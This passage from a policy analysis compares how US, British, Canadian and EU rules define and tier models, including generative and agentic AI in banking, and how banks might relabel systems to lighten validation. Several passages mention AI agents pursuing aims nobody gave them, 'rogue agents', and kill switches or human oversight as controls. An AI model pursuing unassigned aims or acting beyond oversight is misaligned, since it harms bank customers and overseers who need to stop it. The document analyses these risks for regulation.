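For models that still meet the definition, the depth of validation now depends largely on materiality, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can often measure it by portfolio size. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk are generally considered more material.

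Two models built with the same technique can therefore need very different treatment. Suppose one logistic regression estimates defaults on $40 billion of mortgages, and another predicts which customers will open a marketing e-mail. The first needs a thorough validation. For the second, the bank may only need to record that the model exists, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material, such as a manager using the same score to set credit limits. An important purpose can also make a model material, even if the portfolio is small.

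Taking a model off the inventory also saves a bank less when it can already do less work on immaterial models. The invented bank in the previous section had 2,000 models and spent an average of 140 hours a year on each. Removing the 500 simplest would save 70,000 hours. Keeping them, classifying them as immaterial and spending two hours a year monitoring each would still save 69,000. So for models of little consequence, the narrower definition adds almost nothing to what tiering already achieves. It saves substantial work on simple methods that inform decisions about a lot of money, like the car-loan forecast, but those are the ones a bank should least want to lose track of.

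A bank could abuse the "immaterial" rating too, since it decides which models are immaterial. But a model rated immaterial stays on record, so an auditor can question the rating later, whereas a system that someone has called a "tool" may not appear on any list.

### Separating the definition from everything else

If banks validate less in 2027 than in 2025, the new definition will be only one of several possible causes. Another is the agencies' statement that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under SR 11-7, banks feared that an examiner's criticism would lead to a worse management rating. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks a law or manages model risk so badly that the practice is "unsafe or unsound", but not against one that has only ignored the guidance.

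Regulators had also recently made it harder in general for bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight that AI-enabled risks require.

Comparing changes in how banks validate ordinary credit models and generative tools might show whether the exclusion had an effect. The guidance still covers ordinary credit models but no longer covers generative tools, and examiners became less likely to criticise a bank over either. If validation falls by about the same amount for both, the exclusion probably had little effect. A much larger fall for generative tools would suggest that the exclusion contributed, although those tools change so quickly that banks might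 have other reasons to review them differently. The comparison would require banks to release figures they now keep private.

### The incentive to call something an agent

The footnote does not define "generative" or "agentic". American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes an AI Lexicon meant to give banks and regulators a common language, because inconsistent terms had already caused confusion and harmed governance. The footnote does not refer to the lexicon.

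This gives banks some room for relabelling. Suppose a bank has a machine-learning model that estimates whether applicants will default, and validating it takes months. The bank adds a language model that collects documents, runs the default model and e-mails the applicant, and calls the whole system an "underwriting agent". If the exclusion covered the whole system, the default model would escape the guidance while doing the same job as before. The bank's case for this would be weak, because the agencies say that their principles still apply to non-generative, non-agentic models, and the default model is still one. But the agencies did not explain how to treat a system that combines such a model with generative or agentic AI.

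Now suppose the bank replaces its model for predicting defaults with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and estimates each applicant's probability of default. The estimate is quantitative, and the bank can check it against later defaults, but SR 26-2 doesn't cover the model because it is generative. The exclusion therefore leaves out some systems that are well suited to validation.

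Relabelling usually makes a system look simpler or less autonomous, but under the 2026 rewrite a bank would gain by making its software look more autonomous. If the new label alone did not convince a reviewer, the bank could most easily justify it by giving the software more freedom to act, which could increase the risk.

The exclusion also groups very different systems together, from an assistant that drafts memos to an agent that trades. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives a warning from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when AAA-rated debt was a broad category that was convenient for almost everyone who used it. For a time, regulators and investors treated all such debt as similarly safe, whether it was a company's bond or a slice of repackaged risky mortgages.

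The incentive is probably weaker than it looks, because a bank can now neglect the guidance whatever it calls its systems. Labels matter more inside the bank. Many banks have their own policies requiring validation for anything they call a model, so a team that avoids the word can launch sooner. But a team that calls its product an agent invites questions from examiners, who became much more interested in agents as the year went on.

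### What still applies, and what banks have done

Systems left out of SR 26-2 are still regulated. In the same footnote, the agencies said that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Banks must also operate safely and soundly whatever technology they use, so the exclusion would be a weak defense for a bank that let an untested agent move customers' money.

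But these general duties are harder to apply in advance. A reviewer who wants to delay a launch can no longer cite guidance that calls for validating this kind of system, and has to argue that the launch would be imprudent. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. It also cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth gives banks another reason to be careful, but the percentage is less striking given that hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021.

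There is little public evidence of how banks responded. A compliance template called *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13* advises firms to keep applying the 2011 principles to Copilot, an AI assistant, and to other generative systems until regulators issue something new, and to prepare documents showing examiners that they are doing so. It doesn't show how many firms followed this advice. Large banks plausibly did something similar, because they already had validation departments and would have had to rewrite their policies to do less. A bank buying its first AI agent in the summer of 2026 had no such established practices to continue.

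### Examiners start asking

The agencies had promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request formally collects comments and creates no duties. The agencies were still only planning it in mid-June, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

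According to Reuters' unnamed sources, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve did not wait for it before they began asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about outside vendors, human oversight and "kill switches" for turning a system off. One source said AI now came up in every examination. The regulators were not yet telling banks what to do, so a bank had to guess which answers would satisfy them.

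Lawyers were already looking for signs of firmer guidance. In May the OCC warned in its half-yearly risk report that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks, and Goodwin took the report as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favoured a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

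In September, state regulators published more concrete material than the federal agencies had. Their national organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This material covers the generative systems that the federal agencies left out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). States supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but several of the largest banks have federal charters.

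Later that month, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The next day, Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Both could be right, since examiners may have enough authority to question a bank about an AI agent even though the bank has no standard to follow when building it.

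By October, the regulators' questions had moved closer to alignment-relevant risk. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of their sources worried about "rogue agents undermining global financial stability". Six months earlier, the agencies had excluded such systems from their main guidance on models.

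### The OCC's examiner framework

On November 4, 201 days after the exclusion, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title follows a recent executive order that renamed AI. The OCC says in a footnote that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which makes the new framework "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems.

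Unlike the April definition, the framework suggests that a bank may classify the risk of each use of AI by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the bank has handed decisions or actions to the software) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. SR 26-2 excludes the agent because it follows fixed rules and the drafting model because it is generative.

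Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises how examiners might assess oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. The difference matters more when the agent acts quickly. If an agent makes 600 payments an hour averaging $2,000, and its supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a fault, $200,000 has already gone out. Examiners might therefore also consider operating volume and whether the bank can reverse an action.

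Several of the suggested controls, most of them ordinary banking precautions, would limit the damage from an agent that pursued an aim nobody gave it. Before deployment, a bank may document what the agent is not designed to do, which systems it can access and when someone should suspend it. Monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance. An agent that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks has an excellent average, but at 50,000 tasks a month it would cause about five incidents a month.

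The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An AI agent that sends payments to the wrong people is an operational risk like any other. This could weaken the incentive to relabel, because a bank can't avoid questions about its payments by renaming the software.

The framework's main weakness is that it sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess their own AI. Banks will probably use it anyway, since they can learn from it what examiners may ask. SR 11-7 was also officially only guidance, and it shaped whole departments. But examiners had more power to criticise then. This framework is also only for the OCC's own staff, so banks under other federal regulators have less reason to follow it.

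### Sorting the five test systems

The table assumes that a bank under the OCC with more than $30 billion in assets uses the first four systems.

| System | A model under SR 26-2? | Within the OCC framework's main focus? |
|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No, simple arithmetic | No |
| B: credit scorecard | Yes | No, the April guidance covers it |
| C: rules-based payments agent | No, deterministic rules | Yes, it closely matches the OCC's own example |
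| D: distilled agent | No, generative and agentic | Yes |
| E: in-house frontier model | No, its developer is not a bank | No, for the same reason |

The spreadsheet is now easier to classify than it was in 2011, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic by name.

A scorecard with a dozen weights probably counts as "complex", because the agencies say their principles apply to traditional statistical models, and a scorecard is a standard example of one. The bank's size matters more. A lender with $5 billion in assets could use the same scorecard to refuse the same kinds of applicants and generally fall outside the guidance. In April, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, so small national banks lost that more specific text too.

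The payments agent was mostly outside SR 11-7 because it does not have to estimate anything. SR 26-2 explicitly excludes it, unless its rules are based on statistical or financial theory. A fraud score that the agent uses can still count as a model, as it could under SR 11-7.

The distilled agent's regulatory status has changed most clearly. Under SR 11-7, a cautious bank could have treated the agent as a model, and an examiner could have asked another bank why it did not. The April footnote removed the argument for treating it as a model. Since November, an OCC examiner can again ask what the agent may do and who can stop it, but the bank has no corresponding duty to validate it.

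Neither document applies to the in-house frontier model. A bank can question a vendor about a model it buys, and SR 26-2 encourages this for the models it covers, but no bank buys a model that its developer has never released.

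## Britain and Canada: a broad definition with graded duties

By the time the American agencies narrowed their definition of "model" in April 2026, supervisors in Britain and Canada had already widened theirs. In both countries a model no longer has to produce a number, so chatbots and other generative AI can count as models. To limit the burden, both supervisors scale the duties to a model's importance, so a bank does much less work on its least important models.

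### Britain: any kind of output

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk management principles, *SS1/23* (2023), in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to all models that inform business decisions, including vendors' models, "regardless of technology". Their definition of a model begins much like the American one of 2011, with a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to input data. But the method only has to turn the data into "output", which can be "quantitative or qualitative", according to the text in Katalysys' *Implementing Model Risk Management Principles (SS1/23)*.

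Suppose a bank's software reads a customer's transactions and recommends a savings account. Under SR 11-7, an American bank could argue that the recommendation is not a "quantitative estimate". A British bank can't use that argument, because the British definition refers to output rather than estimates. Exact arithmetic produces output too, so the British definition, read literally, covers a spreadsheet that calculates interest.

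The PRA probably didn't intend that, since it deals separately with "material deterministic quantitative methods", which are fixed rules or algorithms that a bank does not classify as models. If they are complex and matter to business decisions, the bank may still need to apply the relevant parts of its model controls to them. Banks therefore have less reason to relabel their software, because a bank that successfully argues that its trading software is "just rules" may still have to test and document it.

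In Britain, a model's tier depends on its materiality and its complexity, which includes how hard it is to explain. Higher-tier models receive more rigorous and more frequent validation.

### What British banks asked for

The PRA received 26 responses to its draft, several of which asked why its definition was wider than the American one. The PRA kept the definition. According to its *PS6/23* (2023), it wanted to cover recommendation systems and other AI with qualitative outputs, and regulators elsewhere, such as Japan's, had already made the same change.

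Several respondents also worried that the passage on deterministic methods would cover calculations not normally called models. The PRA kept that passage too, but gave examples of what it meant, such as electronic trading systems with many interdependent parts and systems for detecting money laundering. American regulators had let banks decide case by case whether anti-money-laundering software was a model, a decision that matters less under the British approach.

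The PRA conceded more on tiering. Seven respondents called its approach too prescriptive, with so many factors that the results would be hard to understand. The PRA then let banks choose their own factors for complexity, as long as they measured it somehow. It refused requests to set a minimum frequency of validation for the lowest tier, because no single minimum would suit every firm and type of model. Under SR 11-7, even a trivial model needed a yearly review. A British bank can in principle do much less for a low-tier model, so it has more to gain from placing a model in a low tier.

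The PRA accepted that a model's vendor need not reveal trade secrets. The bank needs only enough documentation to validate its own use of the model.

The largest concession was about which firms to cover. The PRA had proposed to include every bank, but the final text applies only to those with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA said it had not yet settled its definition of smaller, simpler firms and would address the other banks later. Almost three years later, the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) still told firms without that permission to assess their stress-test models against an older document. So Britain's very broad definition of "model" applies to a limited group of banks. A lender outside the group could use the same credit model and have only a general duty to manage its risks.

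### Canada: AI by name

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The guideline defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. The 2017 version covered only deposit-takers, and only methods that produced "quantitative estimates".

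Naming AI and machine learning prevents most arguments about whether a chatbot is a model. Lists of techniques usually go out of date, but this one only gives examples, so a new technique can still fall under the rest of the definition.

Each model gets a risk rating, OSFI's term for a tier. The rating depends partly on quantities, such as the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers, and partly on judgments about the model's purpose, its effect on customers, and its "complexity or level of autonomy". The rating determines how often reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs, and how senior a person must approve it.

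OSFI's rating measures inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. This prevents a bank from using thorough validation to lower a model's rating, then using the lower rating to justify less validation. But autonomy is part of inherent risk, so a bank might still get a lower rating by adding an employee who nominally approves each decision. Yew and colleagues predicted this kind of manoeuvre under AI laws.

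Banks may exempt models with negligible risk from most duties, but they have to approve and track each exemption. They also have to record six facts about every model they identify, including its owner, its rating and whether it came from a vendor. Models with more than negligible risk go into the full inventory, which requires eleven more facts, such as approved uses, known limitations and the date of the next review. A tool that corrects grammar in e-mails might therefore need only a few minutes of paperwork, and an auditor could still find it.

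### What Canadian firms asked for

The law firm Osler argued that OSFI's 2023 draft was broad enough to cover activities with no meaningful risk. The firm wanted an exclusion for AI that generates content without supporting decisions, and warned that Canadian institutions might otherwise adopt useful technology more slowly than foreign competitors.

OSFI responded to comments like these in a letter accompanying the final text, Munipalle's *Guideline E-23*, and left the definition "intentionally broad". Firms had asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents or drafting marketing e-mails, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI did not exempt these uses, and told firms to make that judgment when they rate each model.

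OSFI seems right about this, because content is hard to separate from decisions. An employee can use the same language model to draft an advertisement and to summarise a loan application. The summary is only content, but if it leaves out a missed payment, the loan officer may approve a loan they would have refused after reading the full file. The two uses can be given different ratings, whereas an exclusion for content would exempt both.

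But Osler also objected that the draft applied the full set of controls to every model regardless of risk, and OSFI did change the draft in response. The final guideline requires the full set only for models with more than negligible risk.

Some institutions said they had hundreds of models and that validating them all would be onerous. OSFI, like the PRA, declined to set a validation frequency and referred them to the rating. It did extend the draft's twelve-month compliance period. Firms had asked for three years, and the May 2027 date gives them a little over a year and a half.

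OSFI conceded least on vendor models. Firms asked to validate vendor updates after they go live, since they often can't control when updates arrive. Munipalle offered no grace period, though a bank may have a policy that allows limited use before validation is complete. If a vendor won't provide documentation, the bank has to solve that problem itself. Firms also asked about "fourth-party" models, such as another company's language model used in a vendor's software. OSFI expects the bank's review to include these models. It did not explain how a bank could examine a model from a company it has no contract with, so the bank may have to rely on testing the outputs, or not buy the product.

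### What tiering does to relabelling

Under a tiered system, a bank can avoid most of the validation work by understating a model's tier, without denying that it is a model. Suppose a top-tier model needs 300 hours of validation every year, and a bottom-tier model needs 30 hours every three years, or 10 a year on average. Removing a top-tier model from the inventory saves 300 hours a year, while moving it to the bottom tier saves 290, or about 97% as much. It is also easier to defend the claim that a system has "low complexity" than the claim that it is "not a model".

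However, the claim stays on record, as the American "immaterial" rating does, so a supervisor can compare a model's tier with the bank's own policy or with the tier another bank gives to a similar model.

The prospect of top-tier duties may also keep firms arguing about the definition. In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held a discussion with senior model-risk managers from ten British banks and building societies. They were still debating what counts as a model, particularly for qualitative outputs and agents, and discussed incentives to "classify or de-classify" systems to manage the workload. They thought simple assistive tools might fall outside the definition and some AI systems were only partly inside it. A broad definition can also be expensive even with tiers. Firms reported a "significant headcount increase" from documenting and managing the additional models and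 deterministic methods, though Oliver Wyman's summary gives no figures.

### Evidence of tiers that are too low

There is some evidence that banks understate the complexity of their AI models. The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms at two meetings that month (PRA, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe instances where a firm's model inventory did not match its tiering policy. In the PRA's example, the policy rates AI models as at least medium complexity, but the inventory lists them as low.

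The PRA did not publish how many firms or models it found, or why the entries were wrong. Some could be careless data entry, or date from before the policy. The tier also depends on more than complexity, so a model with the wrong complexity rating could still be in the right tier because a lot of money depends on it. The evidence shows that classifications can be too low by a bank's own standards, but not that banks set them too low on purpose. It also supports keeping records, because the PRA could find the mismatch only by comparing two of the firm's own documents.

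A bank could also follow its policy exactly and still assign its models too low a tier. Suppose the policy treats a credit model as highly material if it covers more than £1 billion of loans, and the bank uses the same machine-learning technique in twelve models, each covering a separate £500 million portfolio. None of the models reaches the threshold, but a flaw in the technique could affect £6 billion of loans. The PRA warned about this kind of accumulation across portfolios and countries.

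Explanations of how a model works can mislead a bank as well. Banks often use statistical techniques to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. PRA staff found that these techniques can rank the inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. For example, income and house value tend to rise together, so a technique might attribute the influence of one to the other. Since explainability is part of the complexity rating, a bank that trusts a neat but wrong explanation could rate the model as simpler than it is.

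Mistakes like these can last because a model's tier determines how closely reviewers examine it. Canadian reviewers can challenge a model's rating, but they may seldom review low-rated models. A bank could reduce this problem by fully reviewing a random sample of its low-tier models each year. If 40 of its 400 low-tier models were in the wrong tier, a sample of 20 would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

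Monitoring has a similar weakness. The PRA found that firms often said the frequency of monitoring depended on a model's tier, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. For AI models that recalibrate themselves, it thought checks every six months might be too infrequent. Many small changes, each too minor to trigger a review, can together produce a model that nobody has validated.

### Generative and agentic AI

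Britain's banks seem fairly content with the broad definition. The Bank of England (2026) reports that at three further meetings in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They were speaking to their own regulator, which might otherwise have written such rules, so their praise is somewhat weaker evidence.

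Several of them said that the usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. The difficulty of validating these systems also makes the American decision to exclude them partly defensible. Britain includes them, which makes banks responsible for validating agents before anyone has settled how to do it.

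The regulators did not change the definition in 2026, but they did not promise to keep it. In April, Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers that they intended to build on the 2023 principles in 2026 and were keeping their "technology-agnostic" approach under review.

Some officials doubt that a human in the loop is enough of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, put more weight on overall accountability. In SS1/23, the PRA already expects a bank to make at least one named senior manager accountable for its model controls. That gives the manager a strong reason to ask questions before launch, but it can't stop an agent halfway through a bad transaction. The PRA's slides suggest fallback models and,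 in extreme cases, "kill switches", mainly for AI whose performance suddenly gets worse. A kill switch would also work on an agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it, if someone noticed in time.

In November 2026 Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its expectations for agentic AI in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. The paper is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, a much wider group than the banks under SS1/23.

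### Sorting the five test systems

The table assumes that the first four systems belong to a British bank covered by SS1/23, or to a Canadian bank after May 2027.

| System | A model in Britain? | A model in Canada? | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | Literally yes, in practice probably not | Probably not | Lowest, if any |
| B: credit scorecard | Yes | Yes | High for a large loan book |
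| C: rules-based payments agent | Unclear, but model controls may apply anyway | Probably | High if it can move a lot of money |
| D: distilled agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on its use, access and autonomy |
| E: in-house frontier model | No, its developer is not a bank | No, for the same reason | None |

A broad definition need not create much compliance work. Even a bank that read the British wording literally could put the spreadsheet in its lowest tier and have a colleague check the formula.

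The scorecard counts as a model in both countries, as it did under both American texts. A small Canadian lender also has to rate it, but SS1/23 probably doesn't cover a small British lender.

Britain and Canada cover the payments agent better than the United States, whose 2026 guidance excludes it. In Britain, a bank that says the agent's rules are not a model still has to consider whether they are complex and material. In Canada, rules that people wrote from experience look like "judgmental assumptions", so the agent probably meets the definition. Its ability to make payments without approval should also raise its rating.

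The distilled agent clearly falls within both definitions, and the main danger is that a bank rates it too low. If the agent sorts employees' e-mail, a rating based on portfolio size would be low because no loans depend on it. But if it can also open attachments, log in to other systems and send messages, it could do a lot of damage while pursuing an aim nobody gave it. OSFI's factors include autonomy and potential security impacts, which should raise the rating. A material change in the agent's use, data or infrastructure, such as gaining access to the payments system, should prompt the bank to reconsider the rating.

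Neither supervisor has authority over frontier models that developers use in-house. Some Canadian firms asked OSFI to apply its deployment section only to models in continuous use. Munipalle refused and told them to pay special attention to models used outside a production environment, where the usual controls may be missing and the risk may be higher than expected. An AI developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research does so under similar conditions.

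## The European Union's AI Act: from a list of techniques to "infers"

British and Canadian supervisors wrote their broad definitions for financial firms, which already employed people to check models. The European Union had to define AI for every industry. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed defining AI by a list of techniques. The member states' governments shortened the list in 2022, and the final AI Act of 2024 replaced it with a test of whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. The Act names credit scoring as a high-risk use, but it is still unclear whether the test covers many ordinary credit scorecards.

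### The list and its critics

The 2021 list, Annex I, applied to software that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals people had set. It had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The third group caused most of the problems. A shop that forecasts next week's sales by fitting a straight line through last year's is using a statistical approach to make a prediction. Critics mainly objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Other academics worried that the list would miss techniques not yet invented and that officials could not update it fast enough.

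The first objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the proposal's duties applied only to certain uses. The shop's forecast would have counted as AI, but the shop would have had no duties to meet. The broad definition mattered for simple software in sensitive uses, such as a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a weighted average of their test scores. Although an employer might reasonably object to documenting that spreadsheet as thoroughly as a neural network, badly chosen weights harm a rejected applicant just as much when the formula is simple.

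Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, defended the broad definition in a 2022 Wired article. She argued that a narrow definition would give companies two bad incentives. They might build an opaque system where a simple one would do, to gain the prestige and investment that come with "AI". They could also avoid oversight by switching to hand-written rules or conventional software, and nobody would check whether those rules were careless or corrupt. Under a broad definition, neither switch would change a company's duties. The second incentive is more convincing, since a company can advertise its product as AI regardless of the legal definition.

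The governments deleted the annex anyway. Their 2022 draft dropped statistics as a separate group and moved the techniques into two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. But one recital listed logistic regression as an example of machine learning, so the narrower draft would have settled the question about scorecards that the final Act left open.

### Seven elements, one of which does most of the work

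The final definition, in Article 3(1), closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The European Commission divided the Act's definition into seven elements in guidelines it issued in February 2025 and formally adopted that July.

| Element | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software of any kind, including quantum computers |
| Autonomy | Some independence from people, though a person may type in the data |
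| Adaptiveness | Optional: the system may keep learning after release |
| Objectives | Explicit, or implicit in the system's behaviour or training data |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or logic applied to encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Influence on an environment | Physical or virtual, including data flows |

Only the fifth element excludes much. Conventional software can meet all the others, as the legal scholar Philipp Hacker pointed out when lawmakers agreed on the final text. For example, a program that blocks a bank card after three wrong PINs runs on a machine, acts without a person and makes a decision that affects the customer.

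The fourth element, explicit or implicit objectives, matters for alignment-relevant risk. The Commission explains that implicit objectives can arise from the training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. The Act also accepts that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, so an agent that has acquired an aim nobody gave it is still an AI system. But the Act's heaviest duties depend on the intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) specifies.

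In the Act, "infers" can mean that a finished system produces an output from an input, as when a spam filter classifies a new e-mail, or that developers use data to derive the model itself. The Commission puts more weight on the second meaning, so an official has to ask how developers built a system as well as what it does. The official can classify two programs differently even if they behave identically, if a person wrote the rules of one and an algorithm learned the rules of the other.

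### What the Commission left out

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions, as in a database search, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of monthly sales.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb that find a good enough answer without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula.
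- **Simple prediction** includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation** include machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth.

The first exclusion is fairly easy to apply, but the chess example is not, because a program that looks ahead through possible moves is searching, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. Age is not a decisive test either. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that software is only basic data processing, yet it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI.

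### The sentence on logistic regression

Suppose a lender's logistic regression predicts default using only the number of late payments. The model starts at −3, adds 0.9 for each late payment, and converts the total *z* into a probability of default with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A borrower with no late payments gets about 5%, and one with two gets about 23%. A person chose the formula, but an algorithm found the values −3 and 0.9 by fitting the model to past loans.

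In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems used to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods" because, although these models have "the capacity to infer", they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

The first part, read literally, excludes software that speeds up regression but leaves open whether regression itself is AI. The examples fit this reading, since a weather simulation has little in common with a scorecard. But the reason given makes more sense if "these models" means the regressions. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* calls the passage confusing and notes that fitting a regression normally has nothing to do with accelerating another method.

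On the second reading, the passage contradicts the Act and other parts of the guidelines. Under Recital 12 of the Act, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing", so any system that can infer does more than basic data processing. Four paragraphs after the passage, the Commission defines basic data processing as software without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, but fitting weights to past loans is both learning and modelling. The Commission also counts fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions as AI. A scorecard trained on loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" learns in the same way, and a fraud detector can itself be a logistic regression.

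Paragraph 49 creates another difficulty by excluding every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are all averages or similarly trivial forecasts, and a scorecard with ten variables does much more than take an average. But the Commission didn't define a "basic" rule. And because the test is based on performance, a lender's neural network that predicted defaults no better than an average would literally fall outside the definition, which the Commission surely didn't intend.

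The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The broader reading of "infers" seems stronger, because lawmakers probably wouldn't have listed credit scoring as high-risk and then excluded one of the most common methods. But a lender that prefers the narrow reading can quote the Commission in its defence.

### Two scorecards that are almost the same

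*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* tests the definition on two scorecards built from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. It grades systems on a scale of how much of their logic comes from data. The scale applies only to systems that learn from data, so it doesn't cover expert systems.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
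| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The weights in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression | Disputed |
| 2 | Which of several preset options to use | Automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | Decision tree | Yes |
| 4 | The features the system looks at | Neural network | Yes |

Both scorecards divide each variable into bands, such as ranges of income, and use logistic regression to give each band a number of points. For the first scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm set the boundaries between bands, and another algorithm chose which variables to include. For the second, people made both choices after studying tables of past defaults. The paper grades a system by its most data-driven part, so the first scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1. If the definition excludes level 1, only the first scorecard counts as AI.

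The results were nearly identical. The first scorecard would correctly rank a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted 85.2% of the time, and the second would do so 85.0% of the time. Two or more recent payments between 30 and 59 days late lowered a borrower's score by 28 points on the first and 29 on the second. The algorithm split monthly income into nine bands instead of six (counting missing values as a band), but two of the nine were assigned the same points.

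Changing a scorecard's classification could therefore take little work. According to the paper, merging two similar bands would leave the first scorecard at level 3, but replacing the algorithm's boundaries with ones chosen by a person would remove its capability to infer. Suppose the algorithm puts a boundary at a monthly income of 3,332.50, and an analyst who has seen this types in 3,000 instead. An official couldn't tell from the finished scorecard whether the analyst made an independent judgment or just rounded the algorithm's number, and would need the development records.

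This partly supports Bryson's argument. A company can escape a narrow definition by switching technique, but the new system need not be much worse. The hand-built scorecard is almost as accurate, and someone has looked at every boundary. The customer mainly loses the Act's checks on how the lender built and tested the scorecard. European banks would still have to satisfy their supervisors, though not every lender is a bank. The data set is small by industry standards, with only ten variables, so a lender with hundreds to choose from could lose more accuracy by building its scorecard by hand.

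### The second filter: Article 6(3)

Providers of high-risk systems, the largest regulated class within the definition, must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Some of these systems are products or safety components of products, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services such as credit.

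Article 6(3) then lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk despite having a listed use. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade that pupils have applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
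- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the relevant legal provisions.

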